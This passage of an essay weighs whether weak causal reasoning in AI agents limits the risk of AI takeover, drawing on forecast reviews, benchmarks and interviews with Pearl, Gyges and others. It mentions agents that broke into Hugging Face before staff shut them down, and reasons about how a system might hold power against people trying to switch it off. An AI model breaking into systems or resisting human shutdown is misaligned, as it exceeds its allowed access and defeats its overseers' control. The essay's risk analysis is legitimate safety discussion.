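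Todd's own forecasts also underestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 he estimated that, if trends continued, AI would score 32% on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, it had passed that level by July.

At least one forecast was too fast. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, had AI advancing from fully automated programming to superintelligence during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, by Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who helped write the scenario, found that measured progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July. At 65%, the scenario's jump to superintelligence would come between late 2027 and mid-2029. They also expected growth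 in computing power and staff to slow, which would delay it. Even so, the slower timeline offers little comfort to anyone counting on three years without serious danger from AI.

These reviews are good evidence against assuming that AI will stay as it is, but weaker evidence that any particular gap will close, because AI can improve a lot on average while some abilities hardly improve. Neither a mathematics score nor a company's revenue measures how well a system can find an unknown cause. Todd's review alone would not have been enough to predict that robots would soon be good at housework. LeCun points out that no robot can yet do what a ten-year-old can, and no car can drive itself everywhere, although teenagers learn to drive with a few hours of practice.

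How quickly a gap closes depends partly on how easily developers can train for it. A computer can generate millions of multiplication problems and check every answer. Direct answers to 4-digit products were mostly wrong in GPT-5.2 and nearly always right in GPT-5.5. Developers could also train agents on simulated systems like those in ACED, where software can score every repair. Nobody knows how much of the resulting skill would carry over to a real factory or a real dispute between people, where experiments take longer and often have no clear result.

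A sceptic can therefore reasonably argue that causal investigation will improve more slowly in the physical world than on computers. Pearl's mathematical argument supports this less than it might seem to, because it is about what a system can learn without information about interventions. When the interviewer asked whether a fleet of robots could supply some of that information by running experiments and sharing the results, Pearl answered "Sure", though he added that he would want to know how people do it.

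### What weak causal investigation may still prevent

The sceptic's argument is most convincing for long projects in unfamiliar physical or social systems, where agents would face the conditions that gave them the most trouble in ACED. An agent could be excellent at software and still be unable to sustain a complicated project in the outside world.

Keeping power against human resistance is probably the clearest example. Gyges (2026), in *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, points out that AI needs electricity, hardware and maintenance, which people provide around the clock, and that people can turn it off. This would be an obstacle even for a system with perfect causal understanding, and a bigger one for a system without it. If a data centre lost electricity, the system would have to work out whether a part had failed, the staff had gone on strike or someone had cut a cable, because each needs a different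 response. It would have to be right about such things repeatedly, for months or years.

Causes are also harder to learn when human opponents are involved. A simulated greenhouse responds to irrigation the same way on the tenth experiment as on the first, but people who have fallen for a trick once start to expect it. Because an intervention may change how people respond, the system could be wrong even if it had perfectly learned how they responded before. Every visible mistake would also give its opponents more warning.

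This is an inference from benchmarks, since no study has tested whether agents can hold on to anything while people try to take it back. A system can also avoid resistance for as long as nobody notices it. OpenAI's staff did not start shutting down the agents that broke into Hugging Face until more than a week after the break-in.

A system could also work for people who already have power. A government that wants to watch its citizens has police, engineers and a good idea of how the country works. Gyges notes that a government once had to pay someone to listen to every call and read every message, while AI can now do most of that work cheaply. Officials would still make the decisions and find out why something had gone wrong, so the system's weak causal understanding would protect very few people. This danger is closer to the concentration of power that worries Marcus than to a takeover by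 machines.

The obstacle matters more for Christiano's warning, which is about a takeover by AI. For him to be right about the next three years, AI systems would have to become much better at handling unfamiliar situations in which people resist, or find a way to take over that mostly avoids such situations. Todd's review makes it unwise to rule out the first, and the attack on Hugging Face shows that agents can sometimes get a long way before anyone resists. But neither gives a probability. Pearl says in the Making Sense interview that anyone who puts a figure like 5% or 20% on the risk is just talking, because no one has a technical way to predict whether people will be able to control such a system.
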